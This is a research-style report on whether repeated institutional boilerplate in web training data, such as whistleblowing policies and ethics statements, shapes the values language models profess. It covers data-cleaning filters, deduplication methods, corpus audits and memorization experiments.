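# How repeated institutional boilerplate in training data affects the values language models profess

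## What institutional boilerplate is and how it could reach a model's stated values

Institutional boilerplate is standard wording that organizations reuse with little change, in texts such as privacy policies, codes of conduct, ethics principles and regulatory notices. In a typical example, Swindon Borough Council's *Whistleblowing Policy* says that the council "is committed to the highest possible standards of honesty, openness and accountability". West Riding FA, a county football association in Yorkshire, opens its own *Whistleblowing Policy* with the same words, except that "we" replaces the council's name. South Derbyshire District Council's *Whistleblowing* page omits "honesty" and ends the sentence differently. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that developers collect from the web, which contains a great many pages like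 these. The question is whether that repetition gives some ways of talking about right and wrong more weight when a model states its values.

Other stock passages appear in the documents of equally varied organisations. A commitment to "conducting our business with honesty and integrity" appears in the policies of an advertising company (Blis' *Whistleblowing* (2021)), a football club (*Whistleblowing Policy* (2024)) and a London conservatoire of music and dance (Trinity Laban's *Whistleblowing policy* (2026)). A common phrase in statements on slavery in supply chains is "acting ethically and with integrity in all our business dealings and relationships". It appears on Autotrader's *Modern slavery act* page, on the bathroom retailer Victorian Plumbing's *Modern Slavery* page, and in the *Modern Slavery Act statement* of ACCA, a professional body for accountants.

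Passages like these carry a normative framing, a way of describing what is right or desirable. Under the Blis policy, an employee who discovers that a manager is stealing should report this "suspected wrongdoing" so that the company can investigate as appropriate and protect the employee's confidentiality. A novelist or a priest might describe the same situation in terms of courage, loyalty or what the thief owes the victims. Both descriptions can lead to the same act, but a model trained on far more text like the policy might use that kind of language when someone asks it what matters.

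### Why organizations copy one another's wording

Much of the copying starts with legal requirements. Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires larger businesses to publish a yearly statement on slavery, and Manchester City Council's *Slavery and human trafficking statement* cites that section. In the United States, stock exchanges require every listed company to have a code of conduct, a rule adopted after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. An organization that has to publish something, and gains nothing by being original, has good reason to reuse wording that another organization's lawyers have already approved.

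Lawyers see little wrong with this. *Plagiarism Pedagogy* (2021), a law review article on how law schools teach about plagiarism, argues that copying without attribution is a large part of ordinary legal practice. Publishers sell books of model contracts so that lawyers will copy them, and courts that work from precedent reward consistency.

Rewording boilerplate can also mislead readers. In the essay *let boilerplate be boilerplate*, a former Bank of England employee recalls a colleague warning that a plain "considering" in a draft would look like a change of policy, because the Bank had written "actively considering" three months earlier. The essay argues that standard wording lets readers know that nothing is new and they can skim. One reader objected that contracts work differently, since each law firm has its own boilerplate and nobody minds the differences as long as the right clauses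 are there. If so, much legal boilerplate repeats exactly within one firm's documents but only loosely across firms, which affects how easily software can detect it.

Organizations without lawyers can get similar boilerplate from templates. UK Youth's example policy, *Whistleblowing policy & procedure* (2022), begins with a blank marked "(insert organisation name)" and then refers to a culture of "openness, integrity and accountability". Every youth club that fills in the blank and posts the result adds another near-copy to the web.

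The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) gave the classic account of such imitation in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983. They argued that once organizations form a recognizable field, their attempts to change make them more and more alike, and they described three kinds of pressure behind this. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others with power over the organization. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members carry the same habits from one employer to the next. The slavery statements look like a result of coercive pressure and the lawyers' model contracts look like a result of normative pressure, though most policies probably reflect all three.

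Institutions also publish ethics statements for their reputations. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing visions of ethical AI*, discuss "ethics-washing", in which a company uses these statements as a reputational asset while product schedules and partnerships determine what it does. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) raises a similar worry about governments that adopt ethical language without acting on it. A model trained on such statements learns the same thing from them whether or not the publisher was sincere.

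Wilfley and colleagues examined 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16, or 3.8%, contained any form of the word "ethics", and most of those used it once. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. So the language an AI company repeats most may be about safety and risk, and anyone who searched a model's answers for "ethics" would miss the influence of that language.

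### How alike the texts are

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, measured copying in AI documentation. They collected model cards, which describe what a model is for and where it fails, from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model library Hugging Face. They also collected README files, which introduce software projects. They used keywords to extract the paragraphs on ethics from each document, then calculated a distance between every pair of documents based on the words used, with 0 meaning identical content. The distances had a clear peak at 0 and most other pairs were far apart, so projects that reused an ethics passage mostly reused it whole.

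The team then grouped together all documents within a distance of 0.1 of each other:

| Source | Documents the keywords first caught | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards on GitHub | 149 | 43 |
| Model cards on Hugging Face | 656 | 281 |
| README files on GitHub | 172 | 150 |

Copying does not explain the whole drop, because the team removed two unreliable keywords before the grouping. Still, the gap between model cards and README files is large. The standard model card template has a section for ethical considerations, and it is plausible that people copy someone else's answer to fill it in.

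Government guidance shows a looser kind of copying. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) read the 1,539 pages of AI guidance that 35 US states and Puerto Rico have issued for schools. Some states had reproduced model guidance from TeachAI, a nonprofit, almost word for word, and 78% of the documents cited it. Data privacy and algorithmic bias were each covered in 97% of the documents. The team found no relationship between a state's priorities and its demographics, resources or party politics, which makes shared sources a better explanation for the similarity than shared circumstances.

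Statements of general AI ethics principles are alike mostly in vocabulary. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) mapped guidelines from companies, research institutions and public bodies, and found that they converged on five principles but differed on what those principles mean. A Council of Europe (2020) review of 116 documents found growing agreement on transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. However, no principle appeared in all 116 documents, and their practical recommendations differed sharply.

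Software can find and delete copied sentences, but it can't do the same with a thousand separately written pages that share no sentences but all name transparency and accountability as important values. Those pages might influence a model at least as much as the copied sentences.

### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a very large text collection. Training then adjusts the model to give the token that actually came next a higher probability in similar contexts. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) likens the task to autocomplete. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using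 example conversations and people's judgements about which answers are better.

Developers usually remove repeated material from the training data before pretraining, a step called deduplication. An exact duplicate matches another text character for character, while a near-duplicate has small changes, such as a different company name. The opening sentences of the Blis and Trinity Laban policies differ by one comma, their second sentences are identical, and their third sentences make the same point about openness and accountability in slightly different words. A program that looks only for exact matches between whole documents would keep both policies.

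A professed value is one that a model states or endorses when asked, or uses to justify an answer. An enacted value is one that shows in what the model chooses or does, whether or not the model ever states it. A model could profess transparency and then leave out the worst figure when summarizing a company's accounts for investors. Boilerplate consists almost entirely of statements that profess values, so professed values are the natural place to look for its influence, though evidence about them does not establish how a model will act.

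### Four links from boilerplate to stated values

For repeated boilerplate to shape what models profess, four things have to be true, and each could turn out false.

1. The text survives data cleaning. Developers filter web pages for quality as well as for duplicates, and a policy that hundreds of organizations share is an obvious target for both filters. Audits of training data can show how much gets through.
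2. Repetition gives the text extra weight. More copies mean more adjustments in the same direction, but the adjustments shrink once the model predicts the passage well, so the thousandth copy may add very little. Memorization experiments bear on this. Researchers give a model the opening of a passage and check whether it can supply the rest.
3. The weight spreads from the boilerplate's own contexts to ordinary questions about values. The best evidence comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers add chosen documents to a model's training and then question the model on related matters. Data attribution, which estimates which training documents are responsible for a given answer, approaches the same link from the other end.
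4. The effect survives post-training. To test this, researchers need the same model at several stages, so that they can compare its answers before and after.

Two kinds of evidence bear on more than one of these links. Researchers have traced one body of text, Chinese state-scripted news, from the training data to models' answers, which tests several links together. Observing deployed models shows only the final output. If the four links hold, we would expect a chatbot to describe its values in the language of a compliance department, but other causes could produce the same result.

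The spread to ordinary questions looks like the most doubtful of the four. Pretraining makes a token more probable in similar contexts, but it is unclear which contexts count as similar. A model might complete the Swindon sentence perfectly after the heading "Whistleblowing Policy" and never draw on it when a user asks whether to lie to a friend. Boilerplate is easy to recognize from its numbered clauses and lists of whom the policy covers, so a model could confine the wording to policies. On the other hand, someone who asks a chatbot what it values is asking a company's product to describe its commitments, and few kinds of human writing resemble the answer more closely than a company's page of commitments. So the effect, if there is one, may be strongest when people ask a model about itself and weaker when they ask about a dilemma of their own. Both arguments need to be tested by experiment.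 Showing that models memorize boilerplate would not be enough, because a model can reproduce a text without adopting its outlook.

### The rival explanation

Models may sound official simply because developers trained them to. Bowman accepted that a base model mirrors its training data, in both its explicit statements on value-laden topics and its implicit biases, but argued that developers have a good deal of control after pretraining, so a deployed model's values need not match any average of the web. The people who compare answers during post-training may prefer careful, impersonal ones, and some developers train models to follow a written list of principles. Bowman also pointed to research in which more examples of unwanted behaviour in pretraining made it easier to steer the model away from that behaviour later, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply absorbed what they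 read. If boilerplate is responsible, a base model should already lean towards institutional language when it completes a statement about values, whereas if developers are responsible, most of the lean should appear during post-training. But developers' written principles and raters' sense of what a proper answer sounds like may themselves owe something to institutional prose, in which case even a lean that appeared only in post-training would come in part from boilerplate.

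## Audits of training data: how much institutional boilerplate survives cleaning

Boilerplate can influence a model only if it is still in the data when training starts, and developers discard most of what they collect. Google built C4, a widely used collection, from a 2019 snapshot of the web. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 1.4 trillion tokens of English text in the raw snapshot and 156 billion in the finished collection, or about 11%. But the cleaning rules mostly target menus, banners and broken text. A page like Swindon's whistleblowing policy contains little of that, so its prose would probably survive, and so would reworked versions on other organizations' sites in many cases. A newer kind of filter, which uses a model to score whole pages for quality, is more likely to remove it.

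### Extraction and line rules

Most collections start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes regular snapshots of the web. Each page arrives as computer code, so a program first has to extract the readable text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used the open-source program trafilatura for this when they built *FineWeb2*, a collection covering more than 1,000 languages. Such programs try to keep a page's main text and drop its menus, headers and footers. This step would probably remove a one-line commitment to equal opportunities in a site's footer but keep the full policy on a page of its own.

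In data-cleaning papers, the "boilerplate" that engineers remove usually refers to menus and cookie banners. The body of a code of conduct counts as main text, although this report calls repeated institutional language boilerplate too.

The next kind of rule deletes single lines. C4's builders found that many pages carried policy notices, so they deleted every line containing certain phrases. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists them: "terms of use", "privacy policy", "cookie policy" and three variants of "uses cookies". Because the rule removes only the lines containing these phrases, a privacy policy loses the lines that mention "privacy policy" but keeps others, such as a promise to handle personal data fairly. (If a whole paragraph forms one line, a single mention removes the paragraph.) Codes of conduct and modern slavery statements rarely contain any of the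 phrases, so the rule removes little from them.

Another C4 rule deletes lines that have fewer than three words or don't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. It removes the heading "Whistleblowing Policy" on both counts but keeps the sentence about honesty, openness and accountability. A model may therefore be trained on the commitment without its title. This matters a little because the title is one cue models could use to confine policy language to policies, though the body of a policy usually shows what it is.

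C4's builders also discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues found that this removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. Official prose seldom contains swear words, so the filter probably increased the share of official prose in the remaining text, though it could easily remove a policy on sexual harassment.

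Newer tools take a similar approach. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*, a documentation page for the company's data-cleaning toolkit, describes a version of C4's phrase rule that developers can still use. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) removes lines with stock phrases about cookies or GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and rejects any page with no lines left. The cleaning instructions in *ReScraper* (2026) list phone numbers, postal addresses and standard copyright footers among the items to delete, but no category on the list covers statements of values.

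### Quality filters

The older quality filters are also sets of rules. The Gopher rules, a common set named after a DeepMind language model, reject pages that are too short or repetitive, or that contain too many symbols or too few common English words. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested whose pages such filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site, and applied ten filters to a random page from each site. Organizations ran about three-quarters of the sites and individuals the rest.

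The Gopher rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 20% from sites about insurance or finance, compared with 40% from online stores and 47% from sites about women's fashion. For individuals' sites, the share removed ranged from 16% for counsellors to 42% for jewelry designers. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from some of the heavily filtered groups, they found many product listings that had probably relied on pictures. Professional sites seem to lose fewer pages because they contain a lot of ordinary prose, and policy pages are almost entirely ordinary prose. However, the researchers sorted sites by topic, so their figures don't separate a law firm's code of conduct from its advice on divorce.

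Filters that use a model to score each page can remove much more institutional text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) took 200 billion tokens of web text that they had already cleaned with rules and deduplicated, and sorted the pages into 24 formats. They then checked how two scoring filters changed the mix. FineWeb-Edu picks pages with high educational value, and DCLM-fasttext picks pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

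| Format | Share of tokens before scoring | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational news, such as press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organizations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Legal notices, such as privacy policies and terms of service | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Knowledge articles, such as encyclopedia entries | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
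| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The three institutional formats make up 5.7% of the text before filtering, 4.2% after filtering with FineWeb-Edu and 1.0% after filtering with DCLM-fasttext. So a developer's choice of filter can change the share of institutional text about fourfold. Wettig and colleagues also searched for the mix of formats that would do best on two standard benchmarks, and that mix cut legal notices to 0.1%. A developer who cares about test scores therefore has reason to remove this material, even with no view on its ethics.

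The 5.7% figure is only a rough guide to the amount of boilerplate. It may be too high because most of a press release is news about one organization. It may also miss some boilerplate, since the scheme has no category for codes of conduct or ethics principles, which could end up under several headings. Even a small share of this collection is a lot of text, with 0.6% amounting to 1.2 billion tokens.

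The DCLM-fasttext filter selects chatbot-like text, yet its column shows that it removes more than four-fifths of companies' "about" pages. This is evidence against a general resemblance between chatbots' writing and those pages, but it is weak because the filter uses only single words and pairs of words, and few of the reference conversations are likely to be about values, since people mostly ask GPT-4 for help with tasks.

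Outsiders mostly don't know which filters the leading companies use. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *What's In My Big Data?* that the developers of GPT-4 and of Google's PaLM-2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. The figures above come from open collections, and the figures for a closed model's data could fall anywhere in that range or outside it.

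### The near-duplicate test

A program can easily remove exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and deleting documents whose codes match. Near-copies need a looser test, usually MinHash. Penedo and colleagues ran MinHash with the settings used for FineWeb, the large English collection they modelled their own on.

The program lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. The overlap between two documents, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long, so the program uses a hash function to turn each run into a number and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals s. The program repeats this with 112 hash functions and sorts the results into 14 buckets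 of 8. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. For a given bucket the chance of that is s⁸, so the chance of a match in at least one bucket is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The web privacy policies collected in *Privacy at Scale* (Srinath, Wilson and Giles, 2020) average 1,410 words. A policy of that length contains 1,406 five-word runs. If another organization copies it and changes only a one-word name, each change breaks five runs. If the policy mentions the name many times, many of the copy's runs will no longer match the original.

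| Pair of documents | Overlap (s) | Chance that the test matches them |
|---|---|---|
| The same policy with the name changed in 20 places | 0.87 | 99.5% |
| The same policy with the name changed in 40 places | 0.75 | 77% |
| The same policy with the name changed in 60 places | 0.65 | 36% |
| Two policies with two-thirds of their wording in common | 0.5 | 5% |
| Two policies with a little under half of their wording in common | 0.3 | 0.1% |
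| Two 1,000-word pages that share one 150-word paragraph | 0.08 | About 1 in 50 million |

These figures assume that no five-word sequence occurs twice in a document and that the name changes are far apart. They also describe a single pair of documents. When hundreds of organizations use one template, a document that fails to match one copy may match another, so close copies in a large group are easier to catch than those in a pair.

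The test therefore works well on pages from youth clubs that only fill in the blanks of a template, but poorly on pages from organizations that adapt one. It misses stock paragraphs in otherwise different pages, which is where much of the boilerplate that expresses values appears. In a modern slavery statement, for example, the promise to act "ethically and with integrity" takes up one sentence, and the rest of the page describes a particular company's suppliers.

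Some developers remove repeated paragraphs. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, trained a model for 34 European languages and used a tool that marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared. If more than half of a document's paragraphs are duplicates, the tool marks the whole document. It would probably catch the matching openings of the Blis and Trinity Laban policies. But the English data was too large for the tool, so the team relied on the original collectors' deduplication. English is probably the language with the most corporate boilerplate, and its stock paragraphs stayed in the data.

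### Copies that developers keep or put back

Developers sometimes keep duplicates deliberately. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they removed duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot but not between snapshots, because models trained on fully deduplicated data did worse. They suggest this may be because, once copies of decent pages are removed, unique but low-quality pages make up a larger share of the remaining data.

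A policy that stays at the same web address for ten years can enter FineWeb many times. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide the best measure of this repetition in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, although they studied news rather than policies. They extracted 118 million articles from FineWeb and FineWeb2, covering every article by state media, meaning news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. When they kept only the latest version of each web address, 58 million remained.

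Nearly all of the difference came from English. The English articles fell from 79 million to 21 million, so the average article had almost four copies. Articles in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million, because FineWeb2 was already deduplicated across all snapshots at once. The team examined 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59% were exact copies, while the others had small differences in headers, footers or layout. Policies also change slowly, so a similar rate of repetition is plausible for them. Any copying between organizations would add to these repeats of a single organization's page.

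FineWeb2 removed more copies and then offered a way to put some back, called rehydration. It recorded how many near-duplicates each remaining document originally had, then checked what share of the documents with each duplicate count its quality rules rejected. Documents with the duplicate count that had the lowest rejection rate get a weight of 10, so they appear ten times in the training data. Those with counts whose rejection rate was above the overall average get a weight of 1, and the rest fall in between. Models trained on the rehydrated data generally performed better.

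In French and most of the other languages the team checked, the rules rejected the most text among documents that had never been repeated and those that had been repeated enormously often. Rehydration therefore favours text with a moderate number of copies. A cookie notice from a million sites would appear once, while an ethics policy with a few dozen near-copies might appear ten times. Penedo and colleagues contrast this with an earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues (2024), which would favour the most widely copied templates because it gave the highest weight to the most duplicated text, repeating anything with over 1,000 duplicates ten times.

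The duplicate count also doesn't separate repeated crawls of one page from copies on different sites. Because FineWeb2 covers 96 snapshots, a council policy that a crawler saved from the same address 20 times looks much like a policy that 20 councils share. Rehydration could therefore add copies of a policy just because its page stayed at the same address. The multiples are large, but measuring how much the extra copies change a model takes memorization experiments.

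### What the audits found

Elazar and colleagues searched ten large collections for exact duplicates. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model, were duplicates. So were over 60% of those in The Pile, partly because its builders had repeated some sources on purpose. C4 had no exact duplicates, but it had groups of pages that differed only slightly, such as phone directory pages that each listed a different number.

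The most repeated texts had no ethical content. In OSCAR, a collection of web text, the most common duplicate was a notice that users must register before they can log in, with 1.8 million copies. In RedPajama it was a template for entries about plant names, with 213,900 copies. Repetition alone therefore can't explain boilerplate's influence, and any account of it has to explain why repeated statements about values would matter when repeated login notices don't. The obvious explanation is that people ask models about values, and the login notice is irrelevant to those questions.

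This audit could not have found most shared policies, because changing a single name makes two documents different. But Elazar and colleagues also built a search tool that counts the documents containing a given phrase, which they used mainly to look for benchmark questions that had leaked into training data. Anyone could use the same method to count documents containing "the highest possible standards of honesty, openness and accountability". Counts for the most common ethical stock phrases would be more useful here than any existing audit.

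Privacy policies are the only kind of boilerplate with a web-scale collection. Srinath and colleagues used URLs from Common Crawl's May 2019 snapshot to collect 1,005,781 English policies from 995,487 websites, about 1.4 billion words. They removed the many near-duplicates within individual websites, which often arose because each regional version of a site carried the same English policy. A few policies from different organizations differed only in the name of the organization or website, and the team kept these by comparing policies only within each website.

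That confirms that organizations copy from each other, but "a few" gives little indication of how often. It also doesn't show how many policies share paragraphs without matching as a whole. Privacy policies also have less to do with values than codes of conduct do. They mostly describe what a company does with data, after a sentence or two about respect and trust.

There are fewer counts of government text. Dodge and colleagues found that a significant portion of C4 came from US government (.gov) websites. US military websites contributed 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages, about 0.02% of the collection. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent website. Government sites also hold weather reports, tax tables and court rulings, so even an exact figure for .gov text would be a poor measure of the amount of ethical language.

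In languages with little text online, a few institutions can supply a large part of the data. Li and colleagues found that state media made up 17.8% of the web pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Public broadcasters independent of government control also supply a large share in some languages, including 6.4% of pages in Scottish Gaelic. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in FineWeb2, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In such a language, the text a model learns from about right and wrong may be mainly religious and include hardly any corporate compliance text.

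### Publishers that leave and text that AI writes

The share of institutional text in a collection also depends on which other sites allow crawlers. Li and colleagues divided state media into outlets whose governments control what they publish and outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages in FineWeb rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It jumped in 2016 because the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again in 2024 because independent outlets had begun to opt out of web crawling and the number of their pages fell several-fold.

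The controlled share rose mainly because independent state media almost vanished. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. The 93% also depends on how the team classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US government's international broadcasters as controlled, which earlier labels did not. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

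Corporate and regulatory text could take up a larger share of new training data, even without institutions writing more of it, if journalism leaves the open web and official pages remain. News publishers have a reason to block crawlers because they sell their articles. Companies publish codes of conduct for outsiders to read, and regulators want their guidance to spread as widely as possible. No audit has yet measured this effect for corporate pages, and quality filters could cancel it out.

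Institutions have also started to write with AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated the share of AI-modified text on three websites that distribute corporate press releases. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the estimates were 2–3%, which must be false positives. They began to rise about half a year after the release, levelling off at around 15% on PRWeb and PRNewswire and going higher on the third site, Newswire. Allowing for the false positives, about one-eighth of the text on the first two sites was probably written or edited by a model.

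Codes of conduct may well be written with AI less often than press releases are, because an organization that can copy wording its lawyers have approved has less need of a chatbot. When companies do use AI to draft statements about their values, the models' phrasing goes back onto the web and into later training data. A filter like DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling GPT-4's conversations, might even score those statements higher than the ones people wrote.

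This makes similar wording in models and institutions harder to interpret. If a chatbot and a company describe their commitments in the same words today, the chatbot may have learned the wording from companies, or the company may have taken it from a chatbot. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing models only with institutional text published before ChatGPT's release.

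## Memorization experiments: what repetition teaches a model

Even after cleaning, training data contains many copies of the same institutional sentences. In theory, these copies can greatly shift a model's predictions, but mostly in places where the boilerplate would appear anyway. Experiments broadly support both points. Models memorize repeated text, including legal boilerplate, but often can't use it when a question comes in a new form.

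### The arithmetic of copies

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a good prediction adds almost nothing and a bad one adds a lot. The loss on a text is the sum over its tokens. If text i appears nᵢ times in the training data, training minimizes:

Σ nᵢ × (loss on text i)

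A policy with 100 copies therefore has as much weight in the total as 100 different texts with the same loss. When several continuations can follow the same words, an ideal predictor, meaning a model that makes this total as small as possible, gives each continuation its share of the copies:

P(continuation) = copies of that continuation ÷ copies of all continuations in that context

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 different ways to complete "What matters most to us is", and 10 of them use compliance language. If each appears once, an ideal predictor gives compliance language a probability of 1%. If each of those 10 appears 100 times and the other 990 still appear once, the probability becomes 1,000/1,990, or about 50%. It would be 9% if those 10 appeared 10 times each, and 91% if they appeared 1,000 times each. Removing every duplicate would return the probability to 1%.

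Differently worded texts can add as much weight as copies. If people wrote 990 new completions in compliance language, all worded differently, the framing would also rise to about 50%, and deduplication wouldn't lower it.

All of this holds only in contexts like those where the boilerplate appears. If the ten compliance texts always follow the heading "Code of Conduct", duplicating them changes an ideal predictor's predictions only after that heading. Most questions people ask a chatbot never appeared word for word in its training data, and the formula doesn't determine how the model will extrapolate to them.

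Extra copies also matter more at some points in a text than at others. When the model gives the correct token a probability of p, training adjusts that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. After "the highest possible standards of honesty, openness and", a model that has seen the sentence often already gives "accountability" a probability near 1, so another copy changes little. At the start of a statement, where many continuations are still possible, each extra copy keeps changing their probabilities. Most memorization experiments prompt the model with a long stretch of the original passage, so they test points where the next token is already nearly certain, while a question about values is closer to the start of a statement.

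### How real models compare with the ideal

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested whether real models reproduce training text as often as an ideal predictor would. They sampled text without a prompt from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared, then scaled the counts to a sample as large as the training data. At that scale, an ideal predictor would produce a sequence with d copies in the training data about d times.

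The real models produced training sequences far less often than that, especially the rare ones. A sequence with 10 copies came out about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy, although the ideal ratio is 10. Repetition therefore gives a particular wording a bigger advantage over unrepeated wordings than the ideal ratio would. The framing may not gain as much, because a model that rarely reproduces a sentence it saw once may still produce many similar sentences, which a count of exact matches would miss.

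In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured how much removing duplicates from training data reduces the text a model copies from it. C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs, yet one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times. The team trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on two more thoroughly deduplicated versions of it. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens that the model trained on C4 generated without a prompt belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, compared with between 0.1% and 0.2% for the other two models. The team noted that licences and templates recur for legal and economic reasons. Organizations copy one another's slavery statements for similar reasons.

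Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested recall with a prompt. They gave GPT-Neo models the opening of a passage from The Pile, which was their training data, and counted the passage as memorized if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They found three patterns:

- Memorization rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range from 2 to about 900, so each doubling added a similar amount.
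- It also rose with model size, by 19 percentage points for a tenfold increase.
- Longer prompts revealed more of it. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of the original text and 65% after 450.

Good guessing explains little of this, since GPT-2, which had not trained on The Pile, completed about 6% of the same passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The 40% is not typical of the training data, because the team chose many highly repeated passages.

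Differences in prompting probably explain most of why returns to copying diminish in these results but grow in those of Kandpal and colleagues. A model that has just read 50 tokens of a passage may need only a few dozen copies in its training data to finish it, so more copies add little. Without a prompt, the passage is one of many things the model could write, and extra copies keep making it more likely. A question like "What do you value?" falls between these cases because it narrows the topic but contains none of the policy's words.

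Models of every size had memorized open-source software licences, among other passages. These licences are the closest thing in this experiment to a code of conduct, because they are standard legal text that organizations reuse with little change. Large models can therefore very likely recite the most common ethics clauses when given the opening lines.

Deduplication may not prevent this for the most widely copied text. Carlini and colleagues also tested the models from Lee's team on passages grouped by how often they appeared in the original C4. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies but did not help for those with more, probably because it always misses some near-copies. If the same is true of boilerplate, deduplication would reduce the influence of moderately common policies more than that of the standard templates.

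One prompt in the same study came from a page of quotations. It included a line attributed to St. Augustine about violence and men of principle, and ended partway through another quotation. The 6-billion-parameter model recited the rest of the page correctly. The smaller models had not memorized the page but still produced moral maxims, and the next two sizes down attributed theirs to famous people. The smallest wrote about "a man's duty to his fellow man" and then got stuck repeating itself. Even the smallest model had learned what kind of moral talk belongs on such a page. We would expect a framing to spread this way within its own kind of document, but the example is weak evidence about other kinds because the prompt had already set the tone.

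### Inserting passages at chosen repeat counts

Experiments on ordinary web data cannot easily isolate the effect of repetition, because heavily repeated passages may also be easier to predict. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing passages at random and inserting them a set number of times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained matching models without the insertions.

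The test most relevant to framing used pairs of sentences that meant the same thing in different words. The team inserted one sentence from each pair into the training data, then checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. After as few as four copies, models began to assign a higher probability to the inserted sentence. But the team tested models on the exact sentence from training, which left open whether a model would use that wording when discussing something else.

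The same number of copies produced weaker memorization in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller collection, so a phrase would have to appear 600 times to match the frequency of four copies in that collection. Common phrases about honesty and integrity could plausibly appear that often. Larger models also memorize text from fewer copies, so fewer than 600 may be enough. Adding web pages also doesn't dilute boilerplate the way it dilutes a single leaked password, because the new pages usually include more policies.

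Memorization also depends on when the model sees a passage. When Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer remembered them. It remembered passages inserted only in the last quarter better than passages spread throughout. Web boilerplate normally appears throughout pretraining, so the model has little chance to forget it. Some quality filters remove most institutional text, so a developer who saved the most strictly filtered pages for the end would weaken the model's memory of boilerplate.

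Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, used a finer scale. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb, and mixed in 33,720 book excerpts that each appeared between 1 and 128 times. They gave the models 100 tokens from an excerpt and measured the probability that they would produce the next 32 exactly. In standard training, recall rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, as in Carlini's experiment. Still, only about 1% of the test passages met the criterion for recall, a probability of at least 0.1% for the full continuation.

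The models recalled the beginnings of excerpts much better than random points inside them. This matters for boilerplate because policies tend to state their values first. Swindon's policy, for example, opens with a commitment to honesty, openness and accountability, and its later clauses cover whom to contact and how long an investigation takes. If the same pattern holds for policies, a model is most likely to remember the sentences that express values.

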